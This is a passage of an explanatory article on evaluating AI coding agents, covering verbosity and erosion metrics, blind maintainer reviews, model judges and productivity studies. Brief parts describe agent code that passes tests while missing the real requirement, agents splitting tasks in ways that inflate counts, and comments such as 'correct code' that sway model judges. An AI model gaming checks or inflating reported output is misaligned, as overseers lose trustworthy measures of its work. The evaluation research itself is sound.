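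The rules are also based partly on waste that people had noticed in agents' code, so they may detect waste more reliably in agents' code than in human code. A high score can also have a legitimate cause. The machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, mostly because it has a separate implementation for each family of models.

Plain line count was the best predictor of trouble at the next checkpoint. Its correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.502, compared with 0.167 for erosion. Its correlation with the next pass rate was −0.212, so longer programs did somewhat worse, while erosion's was −0.018, practically zero. Some of the link with cost is automatic, because an agent has to read the program and every token costs money. Still, the results fit Dijkstra's view of lines as a cost.

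*If coding is solved, what now?* (Sebastian, 2026) reports that when the software company Earendil looked for a way to measure sloppy code, the change in the number of lines was a surprisingly effective sign of it. Sebastian expects this measure to stop working once anyone optimizes for it.

### Newer models

The models in the paper are no longer the strongest. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund the benchmark, has published results for several later models on its leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*. The table compares some of these with two models from the paper. Each model's reasoning effort setting is in brackets.

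| Code by | Strict rate | Core rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (high) | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 | $3.17 |
| GPT 5.5 (high) | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Fable 5.1 (extra high) | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Opus 5.5 (medium) | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Opus 5.5 (extra high) | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
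| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| People (473 repositories) | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |

At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra wrote code with a lower verbosity score than the average human repository, so the paper's finding that agents' code is 2.3 times as verbose as human code no longer holds for every model. The code's erosion score was still well above the human average. The strict rate has barely risen, with GPT-6 Astra solving 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT 5.5.

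More reasoning made the code cleaner for both models tested at two reasoning settings, but it cost three to four times as much. It didn't reliably make the code more correct, since Opus 5.5 solved slightly fewer checkpoints at the higher setting.

GPT-6 Astra's 0.03 lead over the human average on verbosity also shouldn't count for much, because a change in how the score is calculated may move it by more than that. An earlier version of Snorkel AI's leaderboard gave GPT 5.5 a verbosity of 0.27, and the current one gives it 0.32. Both versions list the same cost and erosion for GPT 5.5, so the two scores presumably come from the same run.

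### Asking for better code

In the main experiment, Orlanski and colleagues asked agents only for a program that met the specification. They also tried an "anti-slop" prompt, with instructions to avoid huge functions, needless checks, variables used only once and similar faults. The table shows its effect on three of the models that received it.

| Model | Strict rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
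|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% → 11.2% | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The scores improved a lot, and GPT 5.5's code became less eroded than the average human repository. The models' code started out better but usually still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Of the three models, only GPT 5.4 had better code at the last checkpoint than at the first. A second prompt, which told agents to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards, had a weaker effect on both scores and lowered the strict rate of all three models.

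GPT 5.5 also solved 11 fewer checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt, possibly because the prompt discourages "extra defensive checks". An agent may struggle to tell an extra check from a necessary one, like the guard against negative withdrawals in the earlier example.

The prompt lists several of the faults that the scores count, so part of the improvement may be specific to those scores. Kadam's tests suggest that asking for quality does not generally produce such an improvement. When models had one attempt at each task, instructions to write good code increased the number of maintainability warnings for every model and hardly changed complexity or the judges' ratings.

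### The line count in the denominator

Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are flagged or duplicated, so padding can improve the score. If 30 of a program's 100 lines are flagged or duplicated, its verbosity is 0.30. If someone then adds 100 useless lines that are neither flagged nor duplicated, it falls to 30/200 = 0.15. The program now scores better than the average human repository, even though it is twice as long and does nothing new.

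If a programmer instead condenses the 70 clean lines into 30 that do the same work, verbosity rises from 0.30 to 30/60 = 0.50. Warnings per 100 lines, the percentage of duplicated code, and the old measure of defects per thousand lines all behave the same way.

Padding can also lower erosion, even though the metric's denominator is not a line count. A pointless four-line function with a complexity of 1 has a mass of 2. Adding twenty of them to the three-function program above raises the total mass from 200 to 240 and lowers erosion from 0.80 to 0.67.

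This affects real comparisons. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, ran three static-analysis tools on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. These are two models' results on hard problems, counting only programs that passed:

| Model | Source lines per program | Pylint warnings per program | Pylint warnings per 100 lines |
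|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.28 | 12.36 | 45.31 |
| Kimi-k1.6 | 42.05 | 15.25 | 36.27 |

Claude Opus 4's code has fewer warnings per program than Kimi-k1.6's, but more per 100 lines. The count per program is the better guide here, because both models had to solve contest problems of the same difficulty and a user gets the whole program. It is still imperfect, because the models did not pass exactly the same problems, and a fair comparison would include only those that both solved. Most of the warnings concerned conventions such as naming and layout, so neither model's code was necessarily hard to maintain.

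Dividing warnings by program size can change whether quality appears to fall on harder problems. The passing programs of OpenAI's o3 averaged 6.41 warnings on easy problems and 9.71 on hard ones, but the number per 100 lines fell from 52.18 to 27.04. Evaluators who publish such a rate should also give the warning count and the line count, so that readers can see which one changed.

### Length and correctness

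Huang and colleagues also found that programs that passed the tests were longer on average than those that failed, and that the more accurate models tended to write longer, more complex code. They suggest that some failing programs were short because they were incomplete. Despite being longer, the passing programs had fewer SonarQube maintainability warnings. The link between length and correctness was weaker when they repeated the analysis with 29 models on the simpler HumanEval exercises.

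The paper gives detailed figures for the most accurate model from each of ten organizations. On hard problems, eight of the ten models wrote passing programs that were shorter than their own average, and on medium problems all ten did. These figures give no reason to think that a longer answer from a given model is more likely to be right.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a strong model passes 80 of 100 tasks, and its passing programs average 30 lines and its failing ones 35. A weak model passes 20 of 100, and its passing programs average 15 lines and its failing ones 20. Each model's passing programs are shorter than its failing ones. But when the two models' programs are pooled, passing programs average 27 lines and failing ones 23, because most of the passing programs come from the model that writes longer programs. An effect like this, along with differences in task difficulty,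 probably explains part of the pooled result.

Short code has its own problems. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared functions written by people and by AI in Python, Java and C, and found that the AI's functions had roughly half as many lines. According to the study, the models probably left out things such as error handling, unusual cases and input checks. A project can easily contain too many functions that each do too little, so this finding is compatible with the complaint that agents write far too much code.

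So neither long nor short code is good in itself. Length becomes informative only once the evaluator knows what the code does.

### AI code in real repositories

Agents usually work alone in benchmarks, but in real projects people choose what to ask for, edit the result and reject some of it, so the code that remains may be quite different from the code produced in a benchmark.

Marchezan and colleagues studied 50 Java and Python projects that had existed since before 2021 and later showed traces of coding agents. They compared each project's code in 2021, before ChatGPT, with its code in 2024 and 2026. Most measures of quality hardly changed. Code smells, patterns that often indicate poor design, were 7.34% less frequent per function in 2026 than in 2021, and the estimated effort to fix maintainability problems was 10.98% lower. In the median Java project, the share of duplicated lines was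 6.4% in 2021 and 6.35% in 2026. In the median Python project, it rose from 3.35% to 4.30% and then fell to 3.55%.

The projects did not grow faster either. The median Java project's code grew by 7.3% a year between the first two dates and 6.1% a year between the last two, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the study can't show that agents improved anything, because it has no comparison group of similar projects that didn't use agents. A trace of an agent also doesn't show how much code the agent wrote, and most of the code in a project more than ten years old may predate agents.

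In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at individual pieces of code instead. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment described. They matched 36,855 functions and similar units, and 7,471 whole files, with code from the same repository written before that repository's first known use of AI.

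The AI code was structurally very similar to the human code. It had more comments but less duplication, with 14.29% of lines duplicated compared with 27.57% in the human code. A security and quality scanner raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code, although high-risk alerts were about equally common in both. The researchers had chosen human code within 20% of the AI code's length whenever they could, so the study was very unlikely to find a real difference in length, and it found none.

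The result for duplication is nearly the opposite of what SlopCodeBench found. Mao and colleagues mostly studied code that a person had requested from a chatbot and added to a project, and the programmers disclosed this in a comment. Such a person can notice that a function already exists. An agent working alone through eight checkpoints has nobody to point this out, so SlopCodeBench's results are a better guide to projects in which people no longer read the code.

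Mao and colleagues found that AI code did worse over time. There was little difference in the first week, but people changed files with AI code more often within 30 and 90 days, and those files took longer to stabilize. The extra changes seemed concentrated in a minority of cases.

*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found a difference sooner. It covers 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025, written by people or by one of five agents. The median pull request changed about 60 lines for people and 376 for Claude Code, counting each edited line as both a deletion and an addition. OpenAI's Codex was an exception, with changes slightly smaller than people's. The size of an agent's changes depends a lot on what people use it for.

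One study measured how much code was rewritten after merging by following 1,560 merged commits from each agent and 1,560 from people for up to three weeks. After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines unchanged, compared with a smaller share of every agent's commits. Agents' code also had more churn and more deletions.

These differences were small. The researchers measured them with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than one from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. For survival, the largest value was 0.14. If there were no ties, that would mean the human commit survived better in 57 of 100 random pairs and the agent's in 43. For churn and deletions, the values ranged from 0.04 to 0.29.

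Some of the gap may come from the kinds of repositories agents work in. About 75% of Codex's pull requests were in repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of pull requests by people, and young personal projects change quickly whoever writes them. Popescu and colleagues sampled commits from repositories of differing popularity to reduce this problem, but popularity is only a rough guide to a project's age and purpose.

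A study of GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, summarized by Kadam, found less favorable results. Unlike Marchezan and colleagues, its researchers compared changes in those projects with changes in others over the same period. Adopting Cursor led to a large but temporary increase in development speed and a lasting increase in static-analysis warnings and complexity. The two studies need not conflict, since a growing project can have more warnings in total but fewer per function. The total matters more to the people who have to deal with the warnings.

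## Having people or models review the code

Duplicated lines and static-analysis warnings are only indirect signs that a change will cause trouble. A project's maintainers judge this directly when they accept or reject a pull request, and an evaluator can have them do the same under controlled conditions. Their time is expensive, so many evaluators use a model judge instead. Both people and models can be influenced by things unrelated to the code's quality, including its length.

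### How to run a blind review

In a blind review, the reviewers don't know who or what wrote each change. This matters because maintainers often react to authorship. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers gave no reason for marking a change except that it looked AI-generated, while others refused on principle to review AI code. Most closed the pull request without comment. Such responses aren't evidence about the code, though they may be a sensible way for an overworked volunteer to run a project.

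An agent's reputation also affects whether its code is merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes that agents had written to make software faster, and found that the merge decision varied with how many of the agent's other pull requests the same repository had merged. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which covers 8,106 fixes by five agents, lists workflow and timing among the reasons that fixes went unmerged, along with failing tests and incomplete fixes. The share of an agent's pull requests that projects merge is therefore a poor substitute for a controlled review.

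The best reviewers are people who currently maintain the project, because they know its conventions and will have to work with the code later. At least two of them should read some of the same changes, so that the evaluator can see how often they disagree. Each reviewer gets the issue, the code as it stood, and the proposed change, in whatever tool they normally use. The evaluator removes names and AI signatures and puts all the descriptions into one format, since a model's style of summary can reveal that it wrote the change. Reviewers should see changes by people and by AI systems mixed in random order.

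The main question for reviewers should be one that maintainers answer every week, whether to merge the code as it is or ask for changes. Reviewers who ask for changes should give the main reason, such as that the code doesn't solve the issue, breaks something else or is badly written. Splitting "badly written" into verbosity, duplication, style and so on is worthwhile because nobody can reconstruct these reasons afterwards.

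The evaluator also needs a baseline of human code, since reviewers reject good human work too. After the review, the evaluator can ask the reviewers to guess who wrote each change. If they guess much better than chance, the review wasn't really blind.

Reviewers should also see test results, because reading the code is not enough. *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran 30 performance fixes that maintainers had merged, and 9 of them brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

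### METR's maintainer study

METR published a review much like this in March 2026. Four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI pull requests for issues from SWE-bench Verified. The pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what wrote each change, and asked them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

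For the baseline, the maintainers reviewed 47 reference patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rest must have been close, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the reference patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches.

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

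adjusted acceptance = share of the model's patches accepted / share of reference patches accepted

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted acceptance is 34/68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every reference patch passes the tests.

The adjustment is reasonable but rough. With only 47 reference patches, the 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted figure in this example could be from 43% to 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Reading the 50% as the share of patches good enough to merge also assumes that reviewers never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad patches and 68% of good ones, the share of good patches, g, would satisfy 0.68g + 0.10(1 − g) = 0.34, so g would be about 41%.

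On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7) higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers accepted its patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

In these rates, every patch that failed the tests counts as one the maintainers would have rejected. Faulty tests could make that assumption wrong, but METR had maintainers look at failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. Correcting for this hardly changed the results.

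The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the pytest figure could reflect the project's standards, that person's taste, or both.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

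The evidence on trends is much weaker. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the difference had the opposite sign.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Are LLMs not getting better*, argued from the same results that merge rates had stopped rising. It compared forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared error of a predicted probability, where lower is better. A constant merge rate scored 0.0100 and a gentle upward slope scored 0.0129. The post concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are far too few to support that conclusion, since noise can easily hide a gradual rise.

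### Why the maintainers asked for changes

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some had poor code quality. The code-quality category included verbose code, bad style and departures from the project's standards. METR doesn't say how many of these rejections were for verbosity, so the study can't show how often maintainers reject AI code for being too long. The tasks also left less room for bloat than most, because the average reference patch changed only about 17 lines.

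The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 4 Opus's patches were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, which could not have been seen from its test score.

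The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't claim to have compared AI with people on equal terms, or to have found a lasting limit on what agents can do. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks and may have recognized some reference patches. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

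### Later evidence on mergeable code

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer models. The closest later work is FrontierCode, for which maintainers of 36 repositories wrote down in advance what they would require of a change. Lu and colleagues say that each of its original 150 tasks took a maintainer more than 40 hours.

In one task, the agent had to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test that compared the program's output would have passed the solution. But if somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, only the first line would go to the new destination. The solution failed because the maintainer had made correct use of the function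 a condition for merging.

FrontierCode's limits on patch size are safer than penalizing every line, because removing a safeguard from a patch already under the limit doesn't improve its score. The limits still depend on the maintainer setting them high enough to allow good solutions.

When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best model scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. A solution that meets all the essential requirements gets a weighted score for its quality, so these figures are not acceptance rates. Cognition publishes a separate pass rate, which is closer to a merge decision, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* charts only the score. The maintainers don't read the submissions, so a fault that none of them foresaw can go unnoticed.

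### Model judges are cheap but lenient

A model judge can review a patch for a few cents. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches at three effort settings, and the 810 reviews cost about $33. The judges could read the repository and run code. Agents had written the patches for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 patches passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct after using stricter tests and checking every label.

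| Judge | Wrong patches accepted, low → high effort | Correct patches rejected, low → high effort | Average cost at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 → 25 of 55 | 2 → 2 of 35 | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 → 27 of 55 | 2 → 3 of 35 | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 → 28 of 55 | 2 → 4 of 35 | $0.01 |

Even the best judge accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Some of those acceptances may have been right, because for 32 of the 55, the issue may not require the behavior that the stricter test checks. That assessment came from Opus 5.5, which was one of the judges. Opus 5.5 also seemed to remember many of the original fixes. It accepted 71% of wrong patches when a memory of the fix influenced its review and 46% otherwise, although harder patches could explain the difference.

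Such a judge is still useful as a filter. If a sixth of the incoming patches are wrong, accepting only those that Opus 5.5 approves at high effort raises the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI review, but the results are not very favorable to the product.

An evaluator should compare a model judge with human decisions before relying on it. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) did this with 292 solutions to merge conflicts, which arise when two people change the same code in incompatible ways. People had accepted every solution the judge accepted, but the judge accepted only 64.6% of the solutions that people had accepted. Its acceptance rate is therefore a cautious minimum for the share that people would accept. The same judge accepted four of five solutions that failed a simple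 structural check, so it makes sense to run such checks first.

### How length affects a model judge

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models judging code react to features that don't affect its behavior. The study used 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong human-written solution per problem. Six models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether each program was correct, before and after the researchers changed its appearance.

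Comments had some of the largest effects. When programs had the words "correct code" at the top, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 83% of the correct Python programs, up from 64%. It also accepted 35% of the wrong ones, up from 19%. Comments describing a different task cut GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 87% to 60%. These comments add very few lines, so their content must matter more than their length.

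The researchers also replaced variable names with random letters. With 24-letter names, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 84% of correct Python programs, up from 80%, and 48% of wrong ones, up from 37%. One-letter names made it stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Longer names don't change the number of lines, so a line count would not reflect the change.

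Adding a single unused function had no consistent direction. On Python programs, it made GPT-4o stricter and Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. Moon and colleagues then added more unused functions, though only for Gemini and only in Python:

| Unused functions added | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
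| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight unused functions made the correct programs nearly six times as long. The judge accepted more of the padded programs, both correct and incorrect, so testing it only on correct ones would wrongly suggest that padding had improved it. The experiment can't show whether the judge responded to the length or to the apparent complexity. Having the judge write test cases before deciding somewhat reduced the effects of the alterations, but made it less accurate on unaltered code.

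Telling a judge that an answer is long can have the reverse effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose between a correct answer and a wrong one. They added short descriptions of the answers without changing the code. One description called the first answer "extended, highly detailed" and the second concise.

Without descriptions, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer about 58% of the time on code-generation tasks, averaged over both orders. When the description called that answer long, the model chose it 29% of the time. Another Qwen model also chose it less often. A GPT model, which the researchers tested only with the correct answer first, dropped from 80% to 70%. When the description called the first answer a "refined revision", Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose it 85% of the time.

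The evidence doesn't show that model judges generally prefer longer code. Large amounts of unused code made one judge more lenient, a small amount had mixed effects, and a label stating its length counted against an answer. All these judges are weaker than current ones, and most could not run the code, so evaluators have to test the judge they plan to use.

### The padding test

A padding test compares a judge's verdicts on a plain program and a longer version that does the same thing. For example, an evaluator could pad the short version of `positives` with a function that nothing calls:

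```python
def scale(values, factor):
    result = []
    for value in values:
        result.append(value * factor)
    return result

def positives(numbers):
    return [n for n in numbers if n > 0]
```

The evaluator should start with about a hundred correct programs and a hundred wrong ones, pad each one, and run the tests on both versions to confirm that the padding hasn't changed the program's behavior. Comments, unused functions and long-winded but working code may have different effects, so it is best to test each kind separately and in different amounts.

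The judge then grades each plain program twice and its padded version once, in separate sessions. The repeat matters because judges sometimes grade the same code differently. Zhao and colleagues gave their GPT judge identical code-generation comparisons twice, and it made the same choice only 85% of the time.

Suppose that, among 100 wrong programs, the verdict changes for 8 between the two plain gradings and for 20 between the first plain grading and the padded one. These counts don't show the direction of the changes. If 17 of the 20 change from reject to accept and 3 change the other way, the judge accepts 14 more wrong programs in the padded grading. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

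If the judge will compare programs in pairs, it should see the plain and padded versions side by side in both orders. Here is an invented result for 100 pairs:

| Choice across the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Padded version both times | 40 |
| Plain version both times | 15 |
| Whichever came first | 30 |
| Whichever came second | 15 |

The padded version wins 70 comparisons when it is shown first and 55 when it is shown second, so part of the preference for it in the first order is a preference for whichever answer comes first. The 55 pairs in which the same version wins in both orders give a cleaner result. The padded version wins 40 of those pairs, or 73%.

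The right result depends on the question. If the judge must choose which program is correct, padding shouldn't matter, so it should pick the padded and plain versions equally often. It should prefer the plain version when the question is which program is easier to maintain.

### Length-controlled scoring

If a judge does favor longer code, an evaluator can try to remove the effect statistically. Length-controlled scoring estimates how often a system would win if its programs were the same length as its rival's. A common approach is logistic regression, which models the odds of winning:

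log(p / (1 − p)) = q + β × d / 100

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers system X's program to system Y's, and d is how many more lines X's program has. The coefficient β is the effect of 100 extra lines on the logarithm of the odds, and q is X's advantage at equal length. The evaluator estimates q and β from many comparisons with different values of d, then sets d to zero to get the length-controlled win rate.

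Suppose X wins 60% of comparisons when its programs are 100 lines longer, so the left side is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If β is 0.5, then q ≈ −0.09, and X's length-controlled win rate is about 48%, just under half.

That is the right correction if the extra lines are padding, but they might check for invalid input, like the guard in the `withdraw` function, or handle cases that Y's programs ignore. The judge would then have a good reason to prefer X, and the formula would remove X's real advantage along with any bias. Singhal and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they balanced their training data by length and their reward model lost most of its ability to predict people's choices.

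The padding test gives a better estimate of β because the added lines are known to do nothing. If padding a program by 100 lines makes it win 55% of comparisons with the plain version, averaged over both orders, β is log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. With this value, X's win rate falls only from 60% to about 55%. This is an approximation too, because the judge may react differently to padding than to the extra lines X naturally writes.

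The evaluator should publish both the original and the length-controlled win rates, and say whether length means lines of code or tokens in the whole response. If the correction changes which system wins, people should read some of the longer programs to see what the extra lines do.

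## Measuring finished work

A merged change may still fail to do what its author promised, or belong to a feature that never reaches a user. It may also have side effects. *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran 30 merged performance fixes and found that 14 of them changed how the program behaved on inputs that the program's tests did not cover. To find out what an AI system has added, an evaluator has to keep tracking the work after the merge and decide at what stage to stop.

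### Choosing an endpoint

The endpoint is the event that makes a piece of work count as finished.

| Endpoint | What it captures | An easy way to improve the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved issues | Tasks that a team listed and then completed | Split one task into several |
| Completed features | Whole projects, each made up of many tasks | Call the feature complete and move the rest to a new project |
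| Releases | New versions that users can get | Release the same changes in smaller batches |
| Use by customers | Whether anybody wanted the software | Advertise it, or switch it on for everyone |
| Time to complete a fixed task | Speed, with the amount of work held constant | Stop the clock early, or skip tests and documentation |

A team can easily raise its count of resolved issues by splitting them. If it resolves 20 issues a month, dividing half of them in two raises the count to 30 for the same work. This can happen unintentionally, since an agent that writes its own task list may divide the work more finely than a person would. One safeguard is to have somebody outside the team estimate, before work starts, how many hours each issue would take a person. The evaluator then adds up the estimated hours for the resolved issues instead of counting the issues.

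Releases and customer use are closer to what a company gets paid for, but they depend on many things besides the code. A company that ships on the first Monday of every month makes 12 releases a year however much its programmers produce, and customers may ignore a good product because a rival is cheaper. Releases are also rare compared with commits, so an evaluator needs many more developers or much more time to detect a small change.

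The right endpoint depends on the decision the measurement is meant to inform. Someone choosing between two coding agents can give both the same tasks and measure how long each takes to produce code that is ready to merge. A company that wants to know whether its agents were worth buying should count resolved issues or completed features, and check some months later whether customers use the results.

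### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at six stages, from lines changed to releases. They combined public activity with Microsoft's confidential records of who had used GitHub Copilot and when. They divided AI coding tools into three generations: autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that work on a task unsupervised and then submit a pull request.

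The researchers used a matched event study, which aligns developers' records by the week each adopted a tool and measures what changed afterwards. People often try a new tool just as they are getting busy, so a rise in output alone would be weak evidence that the tool caused it. They therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier, and subtracted that developer's change in output from the adopter's. Going back a year kept undetected users of the new tools out of the comparison group. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

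| Output per developer | Interactive agents | All three generations combined |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +741% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +65% | +150% |
| Repositories worked on | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +20% | +30% |

The combined figures are sums of separate estimates. For releases, the researchers got 30% by adding 10% from autocomplete, measured on people who adopted it in 2022, to 20% from interactive agents, measured on people who adopted them in 2025. They had no estimate for autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. So nobody observed a group of developers whose releases rose by 30%, and that figure is not comparable to the 741% figure for lines, which is for interactive agents alone.

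A 741% rise means 8.4 times as many lines, close to the eightfold increase Anthropic reported for its engineers. On GitHub, the 741% rise came with only 1.2 times as many releases, or about seven times as many lines per release. That ratio is rough because the lines and releases come from partly different people. The researchers could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had made at least one in the 11 weeks before adoption, a group that included about 2,800 of the 17,000 Claude Code users.

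The percentages also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. This matters because the least active quarter of interactive-agent users increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. A company of full-time programmers should probably expect an increase closer to 62%.

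Claude Code users made 29% more releases, while the estimated increases for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were 1.3% and 0.2%, neither distinguishable from zero. This may reflect differences between the tools, or Claude Code may have attracted people who were more likely to benefit.

To see how much of the effect came from busy people trying new tools, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, was followed by a lasting 23% rise in commits. Docker itself may have caused some of that rise, so 23% is a cautious upper limit on the bias, and it is far below the 109% for interactive agents.

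### New apps and their users

Releases on GitHub include many small projects that hardly anybody installs, so the researchers also looked at app marketplaces. New iPhone and iPad apps numbered 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New Google Play apps fell to about 42,000 a month in January 2025 after a long decline, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

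For the first three marketplaces, the researchers added up how much each month's new apps were used in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and by downloads on the other two. The total stayed roughly flat on Apple's store and Google Play. It fell for Chrome extensions, but it had already been falling before agents arrived. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

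Demirer and colleagues conclude from this rising share that the additional apps did not give people software better suited to their tastes. That goes a little too far, because if the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least 10 ratings would still rise by a third. Three months is also a short time for an unknown app to attract users. The flat totals are stronger evidence, and they rule out a large early increase in use. As the researchers say, their data can't show whether the new apps were poor or people never came across them.

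### A model of the bottleneck

To explain why the effects shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as review, design and coordination. The size of the effects depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the two must be combined in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines, while at high values plenty of code can make up for a shortage of review. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, so if human effort became 1% more expensive relative to code, developers would raise the ratio of code to effort by only about 0.25%.

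With that elasticity, a single stage looks like this:

output = (0.5·X⁻³ + 0.5·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the amount of code coming in, H is the human effort at this stage, and both equal 1 before AI arrives. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The two weights of 0.5 are illustrative.

If AI multiplies the code by eight and human effort stays the same, X⁻³ falls to 1/512 and output is (0.001 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Doubling the code would give 1.21, and an unlimited amount would give only 1.26. If human effort also rises by half, output rises to 1.89. Once there is much more code than people can deal with, nearly all further gains have to come from increasing human effort.

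In the version that the researchers fitted to data, the weight on the incoming work is about 0.75 and the weight on human effort about 0.25, the same at every stage. They fitted it to autocomplete alone, which helps only with writing lines. Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines, so the model predicts (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54 times as many files. That result goes into the formula again to predict commits, and so on. Starting from the measured increase in lines, the rounded values give these predictions:

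| Output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured | Interactive agents, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
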